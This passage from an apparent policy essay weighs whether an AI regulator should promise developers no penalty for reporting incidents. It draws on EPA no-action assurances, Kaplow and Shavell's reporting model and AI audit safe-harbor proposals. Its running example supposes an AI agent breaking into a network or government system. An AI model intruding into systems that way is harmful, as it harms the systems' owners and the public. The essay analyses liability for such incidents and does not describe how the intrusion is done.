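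In the model, a completely reliable promise of no penalty also weakens deterrence. In the starting case, a developer that stays silent expects a break-in to cost $2 million. With the promise, it could report and expect to pay only the $1 million in other claims, so it would have less reason to prevent the break-in. Kaplow and Shavell avoided this problem by having people pay when they report.

Public accountability is the reason officials have stressed most in 2026. Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product attacks someone, which left little room for exempting AI developers, and the Super Intelligence Force demanded both incident reports and cooperation with law enforcement. Voters who have just learned that an AI agent entered a government system may reasonably object if an earlier administration has promised not to act. A revocable policy at least lets current officials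 answer for the decision.

The EPA later narrowed the exceptions in its 1984 policy, which had given research as an example of when a promise might be justified. *Policy Against "No Action" Assurances* (Giles, 2014) ended the use of such promises for research. Giles, who ran the agency's enforcement office, explained that staff had rarely needed them because they had many other legal ways to gather information, and that the practice put enforcement lawyers in charge of overseeing research. An AI agency may be in a weaker position, because much of what the US government learns about unreleased models comes from voluntary access. An agency that cannot demand test results has a better reason to offer something in return for them.

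Third parties can also challenge a promise that suits the company receiving it. In July 2018 the EPA announced that it would not enforce a production limit against small manufacturers of "glider" trucks, which combine new bodies with old, highly polluting engines. In a document published by the State Impact Center, several states objected that the agency was suspending its own regulation without following the required procedure and violating its policy against such assurances. The agency withdrew the promise within three weeks. An assurance for AI reports would be easier to defend, because it would limit how the agency used information without permitting anyone to break the law. But someone other than the agency could still end the policy, and companies deciding whether to report should account for that risk.

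### Who bears the risk, and how conditions can reduce it

From a reporting developer's point of view, the EPA's reasoning is flawed because a revocable promise puts the whole risk of a change of mind on the developer, which cannot prevent it. The developer must decide whether to report, and cannot take the report back, before the agency reads it and decides whether to keep its promise. If the agency says it needs flexibility because it does not know what the reports will contain, the developer can answer that it is being asked to bear the risk created by the agency's uncertainty.

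An agency can remove much of that uncertainty by attaching conditions to the promise in advance. It could exclude deliberate intrusions and false or incomplete reports, much as the EPA excluded crimes and serious harm from its audit policy. The developer could then check whether it qualified before filing a report. Unlike a right to withdraw, a condition requires the agency to show that the developer broke it, as prosecutors tried and failed to do with Stolt-Nielsen.

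Vague conditions would bring back much of the risk. If the agency excludes "serious" incidents without defining them, or covers only "inadvertent" ones, the developer may not know whether the promise applies until a court decides. Even with clear conditions, an agency cannot foresee every case it will regret having excused. It has to accept some of these cases to get the reports, and it should bear the consequences rather than shift them to a developer that met every condition.

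The argument from public accountability is easier to answer. A new administration can withdraw the policy for future reports and still honor it for reports the agency already holds. It then controls the policy from that day on and, as Price argued about DACA, is no worse off than if the government had never made the promise.

Proposals for AI auditing already use conditions in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for safety research and audits carried out in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection would have to avoid a "liability gap", presumably one in which nobody is answerable for harm. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models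 responsibly. That proposal puts developers in the agency's position, since researchers would have to trust a company to keep its promise about work that might embarrass it.

These safe harbors would mainly protect the people doing the testing. In the running example, an outside auditor that followed the agreed procedures might avoid liability if its test set off the break-in, while the developer remained liable for leaving the network open. The developer would need separate protection for its own report. The terms on which auditors hold and share their findings will soon matter to the six companies that have agreed to hire them.

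Another way to divide the risk is Kaplow and Shavell's original solution, in which the agency charges a small penalty and commits itself not to increase it. Suppose a regulation set a fixed penalty of $500,000 for a promptly reported break-in and barred the agency from seeking more. With $1 million in other claims, reporting would cost the developer $1.5 million, compared with $2 million for not reporting. Reporting under an assurance of no penalty, with a 15% chance that the assurance fails, would cost it $2.5 million. On these figures, the developer should prefer the fixed penalty to the revocable assurance, and the public would see the company pay something for what its agent did.
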